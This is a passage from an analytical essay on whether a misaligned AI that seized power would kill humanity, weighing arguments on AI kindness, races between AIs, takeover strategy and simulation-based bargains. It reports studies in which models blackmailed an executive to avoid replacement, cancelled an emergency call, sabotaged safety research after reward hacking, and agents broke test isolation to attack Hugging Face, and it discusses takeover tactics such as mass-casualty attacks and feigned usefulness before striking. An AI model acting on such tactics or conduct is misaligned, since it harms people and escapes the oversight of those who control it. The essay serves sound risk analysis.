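Soares thinks people evolved kindness in a way that AI training is unlikely to repeat. Kind ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted them and allied with them. But an agent can also win allies by building a record of honesty, or by making its reasoning easy to inspect, without adopting anyone else's wishes. Even agents that adopt each other's wishes could differ in how fully they do so, how patient they are and what they regard as cheating.

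He also suspects that empathy depends on how human brains work. People may model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain hurts a little. An AI that modelled people with separate machinery could predict their pain perfectly without wanting to prevent it.

Any kindness that did arise would then have to survive the AI's attempts to resolve conflicts among its goals. Soares imagines an AI that notices it is kind only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. A person might resolve that inconsistency by caring about distant people too, but the AI might instead stop caring about the human in front of it.

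Yudkowsky lists about ten things that made people kind, including their need to trade favours and their habit of living among allies. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky thinks evolved aliens might occasionally be kind for similar reasons, but AIs practically never would. Christiano thinks a long list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten independent factors each add some kindness, their differences tend to average out, and the total varies only about a third as much, relative to its mean, as a single factor would. Other minds would then have their own ten factors and end up roughly as kind.

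This works if each factor adds some kindness on its own. If kindness requires all ten together, and each independently has an even chance, the probability of kindness is 1 in 1,024. Neither Christiano nor Soares shows which description is right. Christiano's is more plausible for the tiny amounts at issue, because warm, reliable kindness is more likely to require all ten factors than a trace of kindness is. But if empathy needs shared machinery, as Soares suspects, one missing factor could remove most of the effect.

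Christiano concedes that an AI will eventually stop being kind if its training includes many cases in which kindness is a serious handicap. Evolution shaped people's motives when they were not very clever and had little time to change those motives afterward, whereas developers keep training an AI as it grows more capable.

### What slight kindness might lead to

Soares also doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He writes that he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An agent may spend less than a trillionth of its resources on something if it prefers a slightly different option.

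He thinks most ways of caring about weaker agents would turn out badly for them. An AI might grant people's wishes, for example, and all but the most careful people might destroy themselves with those wishes. Christiano answers that someone who wants to help will usually try something else on seeing that the recipients hate the help. He thinks ordinary respect for people's choices is enough to rule out murdering them. Another participant asked why an agent worried about harming aliens by helping them wouldn't simply leave them alone. That would work if the agent stayed away from them, but an AI whose factories were heating the planet would have to do something to keep people alive.

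After the exchange, Soares wrote that he had become somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep existing people and warp them to suit its tastes instead of killing them. He was unsure whether his confidence in the bleaker outcome was above 90%.

One reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of a wish to protect weak agents shouldn't also have a trillionth of a wish to watch its enemies suffer. The argument that an AI would have a jumble of preferences applies equally to cruel ones. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about people that conflicted with their survival. He was disputing only predictions that assume the AI doesn't care at all, such as that it would kill people because that was the easiest way to avoid future trouble. If small preferences of both kinds are likely, the outcome depends on which is larger, and nobody has offered a way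 to estimate that.

### Building a better version of people

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects that an AI that valued something about people would build beings with more of it and lose interest in the originals. He gives the example of an AI trained on human writing, whose ideal human might be a mind optimised for producing internet text. Such an AI would see the eight billion existing people as poor copies of that ideal.

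Habryka thinks he might stop giving special weight to beings just because they were alive in 2022. Another participant in the discussion loathed factory farming and would have spent a large part of their own money to end it, but would not have minded a future without chickens. Someone can wish a creature well without wanting creatures like it to exist, and wishing them well does not by itself prevent their extinction.

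But hardly anyone with godlike powers would take a friend apart to assemble a better one. Those who make the replacement objection answer that this attitude to friends has an unusual history. Over thousands of years, people who were badly cared for complained, and those caring for them had to adjust. An AI's developers can also complain and retrain it, but they have had only a few years to do so, and they can't push back once the AI holds all the power.

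Greenblatt thinks Habryka's view implies that people who reflected for long enough would choose to end the human race in favour of something better. He finds this implausible. He might be content to disappear himself if the resources had a better use, but he expects that most people, and many aliens, would want to preserve anyone who objected to dying.

Another reply is that an AI starting to revise its own values would try to avoid changes that led to something it would now find horrifying, so a slightly kind AI would protect its kindness. Habryka doesn't expect the process to feel horrifying to the AI. Each step could seem like a better understanding of what kindness had meant all along, just as people who stopped believing in the gods didn't feel they were abandoning anyone.

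The objection is sound against an AI that values a type of thing, such as humans in general, rather than particular individuals. Such an AI would treat every atom in a human body as material for an improved human, and would gain nothing by keeping the originals. The objection is much weaker against an AI that gives even a billionth of its concern to the particular people who exist, since that AI could leave them the Earth and fill the rest of the reachable universe with improved humans. So the disagreement is again about whether an AI's jumble of preferences would include some concern for existing people.

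### Competition between AIs

A small amount of kindness might also disappear after training, if many AIs competed and the less kind ones copied themselves faster. But if kindness slowed an AI's growth by only a billionth in each generation, the AI would be just 0.1% behind its competitors after a million generations.

However, saving people would set an AI back mostly at the start, by delaying its growth. If two AIs are racing and one pauses for a month to build shelters, its industry ends up about 6% smaller than the other's if industry doubles every year, and half the size if it doubles every month. An AI at war might lose because of such a pause, though the pause would make no noticeable difference to a patient AI with no rivals.

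Greenblatt points out that an AI could keep its kindness and postpone acting on it. Competition need not remove an AI's other values, because any AI that wanted power in the long run would do whatever it took to compete. But people would be dead by the time the competition ended. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that the AIs would agree to stop before they boiled the oceans. If he is wrong, slight concern for people would not save them, even if every competing AI had it.

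### Respect as a limit on action

So far, kindness has meant a quantity that an AI weighs against other things. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith describes a different kind, which is treating the wishes of others as a reason in themselves. He points out that a strict utilitarian with unlimited power would also kill everyone, to turn their atoms into the most efficient possible pleasure, so a preference for happiness over paper clips is no protection. Most people are stopped from behaving this way by their respect for what others want.

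Carlsmith uses an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer by aliens who were far slower than he was and ran their society in ways he disliked. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them to escape. The aliens don't want to die, and for a nice person that counts against killing them, even if the person would like to change much about their society.

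Carlsmith connects this with the boundaries that let people with different values live together. He imagines law-abiding citizens who want to spend all their money on paper clips. Their neighbours may find the hobby pointless but don't seize the paper clips to make something better.

If an AI respected people in this way, the replacement objection would be much weaker. The AI would look for the best plan among those that killed nobody. Its rule against killing would keep it from weighing people's lives against a world of improved humans, however much better that world seemed to it, or against any number of galaxies it could gain.

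But an agent that has a rule and doesn't care about what the rule protects will look for ways to get what it wants without technically breaking the rule. An AI that would never kill anyone directly might still run factories whose waste heat killed everyone, unless the rule covered side effects. People often have stricter rules about killing animals than about destroying their habitats.

A rule that forbade killing people but allowed taking over the world would also be odd. Carlsmith lists overthrowing the government and stealing people's property alongside killing as violations of the same deep norms. An AI that had taken over the world would already have broken most of them. It could still follow a narrower rule against killing, but its respect for boundaries would be weaker evidence of safety after a takeover than before one. Carlsmith describes what human niceness consists of. He doesn't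 claim that AIs will be nice, and he allows that Yudkowsky may be right to think niceness won't arise in them by default.

### Minds made from human text

Arguments about all possible minds may have little bearing on the minds that companies are building. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and developers then train them further to be helpful and harmless. Both stages give a model some familiarity with kindness, but also with everything else in human writing, which reflects people like Stalin as well as people like the Buddha.

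The case for optimism is clearest for an imitation learner, an AI trained only to predict what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would accept everyone's extinction if they did. Taking control and then letting everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, which a very capable imitator should avoid.

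Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that such an AI would be deadly anyway. In most of these, some part of the program develops its own aims. For example, a part that directs the imitator's attention might want better predictions, and so might try to seize the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. A model of the world in which its choices have no other effects fits everything it has observed, and is simpler than one in which they also affect the Earth. The part would have no reason to think it could seize anything.

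A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of the paper disputed the first step of its argument. The commenter argued that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to, so we can't infer from this what people would do if they could. Someone replied that a person with $10 million has little desire to take big risks for $10 trillion. The first commenter thought that at least a tenth of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could have it and spend it.

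However, the commenter was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want humanity to go extinct. This second step is the one that matters for the probability of extinction given takeover. If an AI that faithfully imitated a person took over, most of Soares's reasons for expecting indifference would not apply.

Most developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Cohen and Hutter do not extend their reassurance to reinforcement learning. They say that the small risk from imitators "stands in stark contrast" to the risk from agents that developers train to be as competent as possible over long periods.

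To stop the second stage from undoing the first, developers commonly penalise the model for departing too far from the imitator it started as. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this may fail. A careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out behaviour just because it has never seen it. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 2^−Δ to the idea that the person will act normally until some new kind of event occurs and then do whatever earns the most reward. For every sequence of actions that follows from this plan, the imitator's probability is at least 2^−Δ times the plan's own. The total penalty for switching to the plan is therefore at most:

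log₂(1 / 2^−Δ) = Δ bits

The limit stays the same however long the AI follows the plan. Δ is roughly the length of the extra computer code needed to describe the plan, which is short for a plan like "get as much reward as possible". If Δ is 20, the imitator assigns the plan a probability of about one in a million, and a developer who allows 20 bits of departure in total has not prevented the AI from following it.

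More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data accumulates, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complicated only extremely slowly. A successful takeover would be unprecedented in this sense, because nobody whose writing the AI learned from has lived through one. Kindness that an AI had learned only from human examples would be least reliable during a takeover.

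The proof is about an ideal predictor, and today's models are too weak to fail in exactly this way. When Cohen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the language model Mixtral, they found that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They also propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, which avoids the problem in theory, but nobody can yet run it in full.

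Whether an AI would care about people therefore depends heavily on how it goes wrong. An AI that learned roughly what people wanted but applied it badly would probably still care about them somewhat. An AI that learned to look good while pursuing an unrelated goal, or that pursued its score as an end in itself, might not care about them at all.

### What existing systems choose

Experiments on existing models give some idea of what training on human text produces, though they can't settle what a superintelligence would want. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and fitted a numerical value to each outcome. More capable models made more consistent choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class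 American.

The unequal exchange rates attracted most of the attention, but they all compare things the model treated as good. A model indifferent to people would have had no reason to prefer saving more of them. So the result suggests that the model cared about human life, and by far more than a billionth, though its concern was partial and competed with some concern for itself.

The researchers assumed that the value of lives saved rises with the logarithm of their number. If this held far beyond the numbers in the experiment, then, counting up from a single survivor, saving 8,000 people would be worth 39% as much as saving eight billion, because ln 8,000 is 39% of ln 8,000,000,000. An AI with such values would go to great lengths to prevent extinction but might accept the death of nearly everyone.

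There is not much reason to take these rankings so literally. The models had to pick one of two options, so a model that would otherwise have treated all lives as equal still ended up with a ranking. It also gave up nothing by choosing an answer. Someone can sincerely prefer that strangers live and still do little for them when helping would interfere with other plans. A later system may also have had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o.

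### Hostile answers from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained no hostility toward people and nothing about their place in the world. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

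When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the model did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone was not responsible. The hostile model seems to have learned what sort of character would secretly give people bad code, and then to have answered other questions as that character. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad medical advice and other harmful guidance. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even though some of their models were very small.

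*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) traced the behaviour to patterns inside the model that correspond to a toxic character. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. This fits an AI that can play many characters, including a villain, better than one with a settled hatred of people.

The models in these experiments became hostile because researchers deliberately trained them on bad examples. Anthropic tested a more realistic cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). A model that learned to cheat on the company's real coding tasks then sabotaged AI safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

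This is evidence against the view that a misaligned AI must be indifferent to people. An AI trained on human text can draw on human malice as well as human kindness, and one that wanted people dead would not spare them just because doing so took few resources. But the hostility was mostly verbal. A model that gives misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions, and answers the rest normally, is not pursuing a plan, and only some of the misaligned answers were hostile to humanity. A system consistent enough to take over the world might have lost this hostile character or made it permanent.

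### Letting someone die

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models from several companies the job of managing email at a fictional firm, with a goal to pursue. Each model then learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

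In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The system had sent an automatic call for help, which the model could cancel. Most of the models Anthropic tested cancelled it in at least some trials, which would have killed him. Anthropic called the setup extremely contrived and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

The experiment can't show whether the model was indifferent to human life, as it appears, or cared about it less than about something else. Saving the executive meant giving up its position and its goal, which were nearly everything the scenario gave it to care about. To save people, an AI that had already won would give up only about a billionth of what it had. Someone who wouldn't die for a stranger might gladly spend a penny to save one. In the blackmail trials, models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that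 blackmail was wrong and then did it anyway, as one would expect if they had some concern but other aims outweighed it.

The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when its reasoning stated that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when its reasoning stated that it was a test. This makes the result more worrying as evidence of how models would act in real situations, though a model's statements are not a reliable measure of whether it has recognized a test.

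### The attack on Hugging Face

In a real incident in July 2026, rather than a fictional scenario, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart during a test of their hacking skills, but that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

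That motive involves no hostility to Hugging Face or to people. The company had information that bore on the agents' scores, and they went after it despite the company's right to be left alone. Among the results from existing systems, this one most resembles the indifference that Soares describes. But no lives were at stake, so it shows that the agents gave too little weight to someone else's property, but not how they would have weighed a death. It is also unclear whether the 500 agents that stayed out had scruples or were just occupied with other tasks.

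The motive may carry over to more capable systems better than the behaviour does. A stronger agent might find out how the scoring worked without breaking in anywhere. But Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent wanting to ensure a high reward for a long time would need extensive control over anything that could interfere, including people.

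## Whether the struggle for control would itself kill everyone

A rival might kill people to win or keep power, regardless of how it felt about them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt warns that a very slight concern for people might save them from a rival's industrial expansion but would probably not save many of them from the takeover. Sparing people during the expansion would use less than a billionth of the resources the rival will eventually have, while sparing them during the takeover could make it lose the struggle and all of those resources.

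### A rival barely stronger than humanity

Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weak AI. A weak AI might threaten a massacre to make people back down, then carry it out if they didn't. It might also have no other way to be sure people were harmless. One of Greenblatt's commenters listed what people could still do against an AI only a little smarter than all of humanity combined, such as launching missiles, sabotaging its machines or building a competitor.

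Suppose a rival compares its chance of keeping power if it kills most people with its chance if it spares them. The difference is the share of its expected winnings it would give up by sparing them. The first two rows of the table use invented numbers, and the third uses Christiano's guess about a very powerful AI.

| Rival's strength | Chance of keeping power if it kills most people | Chance if it spares them | Concern needed to spare them |
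|---|---|---|---|
| Barely stronger than people | 70% | 50% | over 20% |
| Clearly stronger | 99% | 98% | over 1% |
| Overwhelmingly stronger | almost 100% | lower by under a billionth | about a billionth |

Even what Greenblatt calls a strong motive, a thousandth of everything the AI cares about, would be enough only in the bottom row.

This complicates Christiano and Greenblatt's argument. The same commenter pointed out that an AI could most easily leave people alive if it became overwhelmingly powerful very fast, which Greenblatt considers the least plausible scenario. Soares does expect a single AI to pull far ahead quickly, which weakens one of his reasons for expecting extinction but not his main one, that the AI would be indifferent to people.

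*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a 2026 post about artificial superintelligences, also argues that weaker AIs would cause more suffering. An AI that barely surpassed people would have to fight a long war by crude methods, and might need people afterwards for labour. But that need for labour would make extinction less likely, because the AI would have to keep its workers alive.

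An AI also wouldn't have to kill everyone to win. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on mass killing as a strategy for an AI, argues that the AI's aim would be to leave humanity unable to recover its position. The essay cites a scenario by Josh Clymer in which a biological weapon kills all but 3% of people, which would leave 240 million alive. Killing far fewer might be enough if the AI grew faster than humanity recovered. Suppose that people were still ten times as powerful as the AI after an attack, but that the AI's power doubled every year while theirs grew by 5%. The AI would overtake them after:

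ln 10 / ln(2 / 1.05) ≈ 3.6 years

Greenblatt asks in his comments whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances of winning much more than killing 30%. If it wouldn't, an AI that killed only to win would have little reason to hunt down the last survivors. The possibility that an AI would kill as a tactic is therefore a better reason to expect billions of deaths than to expect extinction.

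### Reasons not to attack

Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily, by many different routes. An AI that might fail also has to consider how bad failure would be and how well it could do without attempting a takeover. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the best peaceful alternative is worth *b*, an AI whose chance of success is *p* should attack only if *p* > *b*.

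A plan for mass killing could easily fall short. As *Extinction Attacks* points out, an AI would have few chances to rehearse a pandemic, so a disease designed to kill billions might kill hundreds of millions. More testing would make the disease more reliable but give people more chances to discover the plan. If a plan had five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan would have only a 59% chance of going unnoticed. If success were worth 1 to the AI and discovery 0, an AI that expected 0.6 from cooperating with people would do better to cooperate.

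A weak rival has the most reason to kill people if it fights, but also the most reason not to fight. It could instead bargain openly, pursue its goals secretly on a small scale, or spend decades being useful while people gave it more and more authority. It could still attack later, when its chances were better.

Carlsmith also considers an AI whose training has left it reluctant to do certain things. If its only route to power involves killing, a reluctance to kill may be enough to stop it, but an AI with many routes can choose one that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. Carlsmith gives this as a reason why such inhibitions might not stop a very strong AI from taking over. It also means that a very strong AI with only a mild reluctance to kill might take over without killing many people.

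An AI might also need human allies for a time. Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill only a small part of a country's population, and he expects low bloodshed to be a good strategy for AIs too. Commenters on his notes objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI wouldn't. He replied that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few of their citizens. Another commenter answered that those rulers still avoid massacres, because sanctions would stop them from selling the minerals.

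The objections are right that an AI would have neither of these motives for restraint. The only part of the comparison that still applies is that a massacre turns bystanders into enemies, and that would matter to an AI only while they could hurt it. Greenblatt's own example is *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that ends, in one version, with AIs killing almost everyone. He points out that killing many people earlier in the story would only have provoked a stronger response, and that by the end, killing them hardly affected the AIs' chances. The need to avoid provoking people therefore only delayed the deaths.

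### Attempts that fail

An AI could also kill a great many people and still fail to take control. Greenblatt counts these deaths in his estimate for takeover if another AI later succeeds. If none does, they fall under the other routes to extinction.

He thinks these deaths are more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because one of them may be in a position to gain from mass killing even if most are not. If each of twenty AIs independently had a 5% chance of being in that position, the chance that at least one was would be 64%. The chance would be lower for twenty copies of the same model, which would probably be in much the same position. A commenter replied that the number of AIs hardly matters, because nearly any AI that people could still threaten would benefit from killing them. That is doubtful for a weak AI, which would risk provoking retaliation.

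Competition also makes risky plans more attractive. Another commenter thought that each AI would want to take over as soon as possible, in case an AI with different goals did so first. If there is a 50% chance that a competitor takes everything while an AI waits, the AI's expected payoff from cooperating falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The five-step plan with a 59% chance of going unnoticed then looks much better.

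People's response to a failed attempt might make a later takeover less likely. *Extinction Attacks* imagines an AI that kills 100 million people and leaves evidence that it was responsible. People would probably shut it down and try to delete every copy. The essay suggests announcing such a policy in advance, and keeping data centres connected to national power grids so that an AI that wrecked a grid would also cut off its own electricity. Both measures would help deter an AI that had not yet attacked. But the threat of deletion might encourage an AI that people had already caught to attack, since it would expect to be deleted anyway.

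### Races between AIs

Christiano thinks that if people die after a takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AIs. Building a few days faster gains the AIs almost nothing as a group, because the universe's resources will still be there a few days later. But it can give one AI a much larger share of them.

Suppose two equally strong AIs control the Earth, and each must decide whether to stop building for a month while people move into shelters. Their industries double every month, and each AI's final share of the universe will match its share of industry at the end of that month. If only one pauses, the other ends up twice as large and gets two thirds of everything. People survive only if both pause, because waste heat from either industry would spread over the whole planet. Let everything within reach be worth 100, and let *w* be the value each AI puts on people's survival.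 Each cell shows what the first AI gets.

| | Second AI pauses | Second AI keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI pauses** | 50 + *w* | 33 |
| **First AI keeps building** | 67 | 50 |

If both pause, they lose about 15 trillionths of the total between them, which is too little to show.

Unless *w* is above 17, each AI does better by continuing to build, whatever the other does. An AI that gave people's survival a billionth of its concern would have a *w* of 0.0000001. Both AIs therefore keep building and people die, although both would have preferred that everyone pause. The result also holds for shorter pauses and slower growth. A two-day pause would still lose an AI 1.2 if the other kept building. If industry doubled only once a year, a month's pause would lose it 1.4, about 14 million times what it would be willing to give up for people.

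An enforceable agreement would remove the two cells in which only one AI pauses. Each AI would then choose between a payoff of 50 if neither paused and 50 + *w*, minus its half of the tiny loss from delay, if both did. The concern for people needed to save them would fall from a sixth of everything the AI valued to less than a hundredth of a billionth. Only one AI would need to care about people, because it could compensate the other for the delay.

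Imperfect enforcement could also be enough to deter cheating. If the AIs could detect a cheater with probability *d* and take away everything it had, cheating would be worth 67 × (1 − *d*). When *d* is above 25%, that is less than the 50 an AI would get by keeping the agreement.

It is uncertain whether AIs could make such agreements. Goldstein expects poor information about each other's strength and promises that aren't binding to be causes of war between AIs and people, and both could also lead to war between AIs. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant expected AIs to divide the universe peacefully and "forget to include humanity in negotiations". Another saw no reason why AIs should find it easier to agree than people do.

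An agreement between AIs could stop them from racing each other, but it would protect people only if at least one of the AIs wanted it to. It would also make it harder for people to play the AIs off against each other. Cooperation between AIs could therefore make a takeover more likely and, if any of them cared about people, less deadly.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, there would be no race, and people's survival would depend on that AI's goals.

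Even in a race, an AI might save a few people without pausing. If it diverted a small fraction *x* of its energy, it would lose about *x*/4 of the total resources. An AI willing to give up a billionth of the total for people could therefore divert four billionths of its energy. If its industry used 5,120 terawatts, this would be about 20 megawatts, enough to support roughly 8,000 people at today's average energy use. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the shelters and the danger that the other AI would destroy them. It also assumes that the AI wants humanity to continue but cares little about how many people survive. But if either AI had these preferences, a race could kill nearly everyone without causing extinction.

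### Levin's case for nearly everyone or hardly anyone

Levin's reply to Greenblatt argues that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost all of them. He doubts that the AI's industry would kill billions as a side effect while the rest survived. For that to happen, the AI would have to care enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but too little to mind when billions died. He thinks people would more likely resist desperately once they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them.

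A struggle for control depends on people still being able to fight when they notice the danger. Waste heat has so little effect at first that the AI's industry would be using more than 250 times as much energy as humanity does now by the time the warming became alarming. Levin says people would die without fighting back only if they lost all their power almost instantly. But they could also lose it over decades, by giving an apparently trustworthy AI control of their factories and weapons.

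He also argues that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until too many patients arrive, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. This is a good reason to expect deaths to rise steeply, but not to expect them to reach 100%. A disease that killed 1% of people with working hospitals and ten times as many without them would still kill only 10%. Once an army is defeated, nobody can stop the victor from killing everyone, but the victor might not do it.

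He next argues that killing about half of humanity is a narrow target. At Hiroshima, people could barely destroy a city centre, but within a few decades they could destroy tens of thousands of them. A superintelligence could similarly acquire the means to kill trillions of people, far more than exist. Suppose the number an AI could kill is equally likely to lie in any factor of ten between a thousand and a quadrillion. Killing between 1% and 99% of humanity means killing between 80 million and 7.9 billion people. That range covers two of the twelve factors of ten, so the chance of landing in it is about 17%.

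The number of people an AI could kill is only an upper limit on the number it would kill. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons can choose to use one or none. Similarly, an AI with far more power than it needed to take control could kill any number of people, or no one.

Levin's last argument is that a rogue AI may be erratic and kill people even when it has nothing to gain. This is a fair objection to estimates that assume a perfectly rational AI. But it fits his own prediction less well than he suggests, because an erratic AI is also more likely to attack too early, or to plan badly and leave many survivors.

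Levin doesn't show how he gets from his 29% for extinction or a tiny captive remnant, 8% for the deaths of between 1% and 99% of people and 63% for fewer than 1% to expected fatalities of about 89% given takeover. The 89% follows if every case in the first two groups is a takeover, no case in the third is, and half of people die on average in the middle group:

(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

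On that reading, the figure leaves no room for an AI that seizes power and kills hardly anyone. Suppose instead that some of the 63% are takeovers of this kind:

| Bloodless takeovers | All takeovers | Extinction or a tiny remnant, given takeover | Expected fatalities given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 78% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% | 62% | 70% |
| 20% | 57% | 51% | 58% |
| 28% | 65% | 45% | 51% |

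The bottom row matches Greenblatt's expected fatalities without changing anything that Levin says about how rare partial killing is.

The two also disagree less about partial outcomes than they seem to. By Levin's figures, 8 of every 37 takeovers (22%) fall in the middle group. Greenblatt gives a 10% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people but not everyone, and his figures imply that about 70% of people die in those cases. He expects the takeover itself to kill a quarter of people on average, but says it could kill a majority or almost nobody. That average could therefore come mostly from extreme outcomes, as Levin would expect.

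Their main disagreement is over whether a misaligned AI could take over with little bloodshed. Levin's arguments about resistance and failing defences suggest this is less likely if people fight openly against an AI that is not much stronger than they are. The arguments are much weaker if the AI is overwhelmingly strong or if people have already given it control.

Levin's first group includes not only extinction but also cases where a tiny captive population survives. So even if bloodless takeovers never happen, his figures imply at most a 78% chance of extinction given takeover. That chance could be much lower if AIs often kept a few thousand people alive.

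## Whether outside parties could give the rival a reason to spare people

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt's estimate relies heavily on such rewards, because without them extinction would be the more likely result of a takeover, by his figures. The rewards could come from aliens the AI might meet later, whoever is running the world if it is a simulation, or distant civilisations that kept control of their own AIs.

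### Selling people to aliens

An AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens or AIs built by aliens. Some might want humans, out of kindness or curiosity, and offer the AI matter or energy in exchange. Others might treat the AI well or badly depending on how it had treated its makers.

An AI that hoped to sell humans to aliens would not have to keep anyone alive while it waited for a buyer. It could record people's brains, let their bodies die, and store the recordings. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise somebody would have conquered the Earth already. Even if both sides travelled at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years. Storing recordings for that long would take far fewer resources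 than feeding people. A buyer who wanted humans would therefore give the AI a reason to save information about them, but only a weak reason to spare them. Aliens who cared how the AI had behaved would give it a stronger reason to spare people, if it could not forge the record of its behaviour.

### An offer made through simulations

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on an internet message board that people could influence a hostile AI by making it suspect it was in a simulation. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* mentions a version of the idea, which he calls anthropic capture. Matolcsi's proposal is more concrete.

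Matolcsi proposes that if humanity keeps control of its AIs and settles a large part of the universe, it should run many simulations of societies on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulations would be accurate enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world. The people running a simulation would test any AI that takes over inside it. To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous competitor, do people no other harm, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do all this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real, and it fails if it tries to find out first. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails can expect at best a computer to run on.

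Suppose an AI takes over the real world. It can't be sure that the world is real, and it may know from posts like Matolcsi's that some people would want to run such tests. For an AI that wants only paper clips, sparing people loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it isn't. The promise is already part of its code by the time it learns whether the world is real.

Let *q* be the probability that the AI is being tested, *R* the reward for passing, and *s* what it loses by sparing people, with *R* and *s* both measured as shares of everything it could otherwise have. It should spare people when:

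*q* × *R* > *s*

The AI loses *s* only if the world is real, so the offer is slightly better than this suggests. Suppose *s* is one billionth and 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

| Chance that the AI is being tested | Smallest reward that works | In galaxies | Donors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | one hundred-millionth | 200 | 80 |
| One in a million | one thousandth | 20 million | 8 million |

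The last column assumes that today's eight billion people would own equal shares of the universe and that each donor would give up a whole share. Matolcsi makes a similar assumption when he suggests that 80 people might be enough.

An offer of ten planets would be far too small in either row. Matolcsi accepts that delay may be the AI's main loss, and he would increase the offer to match. If aliens were approaching from 100 million light years away in every direction, a year's delay could lose the AI about three parts in 100 million of what it could reach. At a 10% chance that the AI is being tested, the offer would then need about 2,400 donors.

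Running more simulations does not make a fixed budget go further. Let *h* be the share of civilisations like ours that keep control, and suppose that each of these spends a share *B* of its resources on *n* tests. There are then *nh* AIs in tests for every 1 − *h* in the real world, but each one that passes gets only *B*/*n*. The *n* cancels, and an AI that calculates expected value should spare people when:

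*hB* > (1 − *h*)*s*

Soares made the same point in the comments on Matolcsi's post, saying that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi agreed that this is true for an AI that calculates this way. He would still run many simulations, in case the AI reasoned more like a person and was swayed by the odds alone.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI that had won could also run simulations and reward younger copies of itself for ignoring the offer. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would take far more resources than the simulations. An AI that wanted only paper clips would never give up more to prevent a rescue than it would lose from the rescue, whereas some people would give up much more than that to save an Earth. This is a good answer if enough civilisations keep control, but if hardly any do, the AIs can offer more than those civilisations can.

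The offer is most attractive to an AI that doesn't want the whole universe. Matolcsi would give an AI that cared only about its own survival a 50% chance of living if it spared people and at most a 25% chance if it didn't. If the AI had a 10% chance of being tested, sparing people would raise its overall chance of survival by at least 2.5 percentage points, and it would give up practically nothing it wanted.

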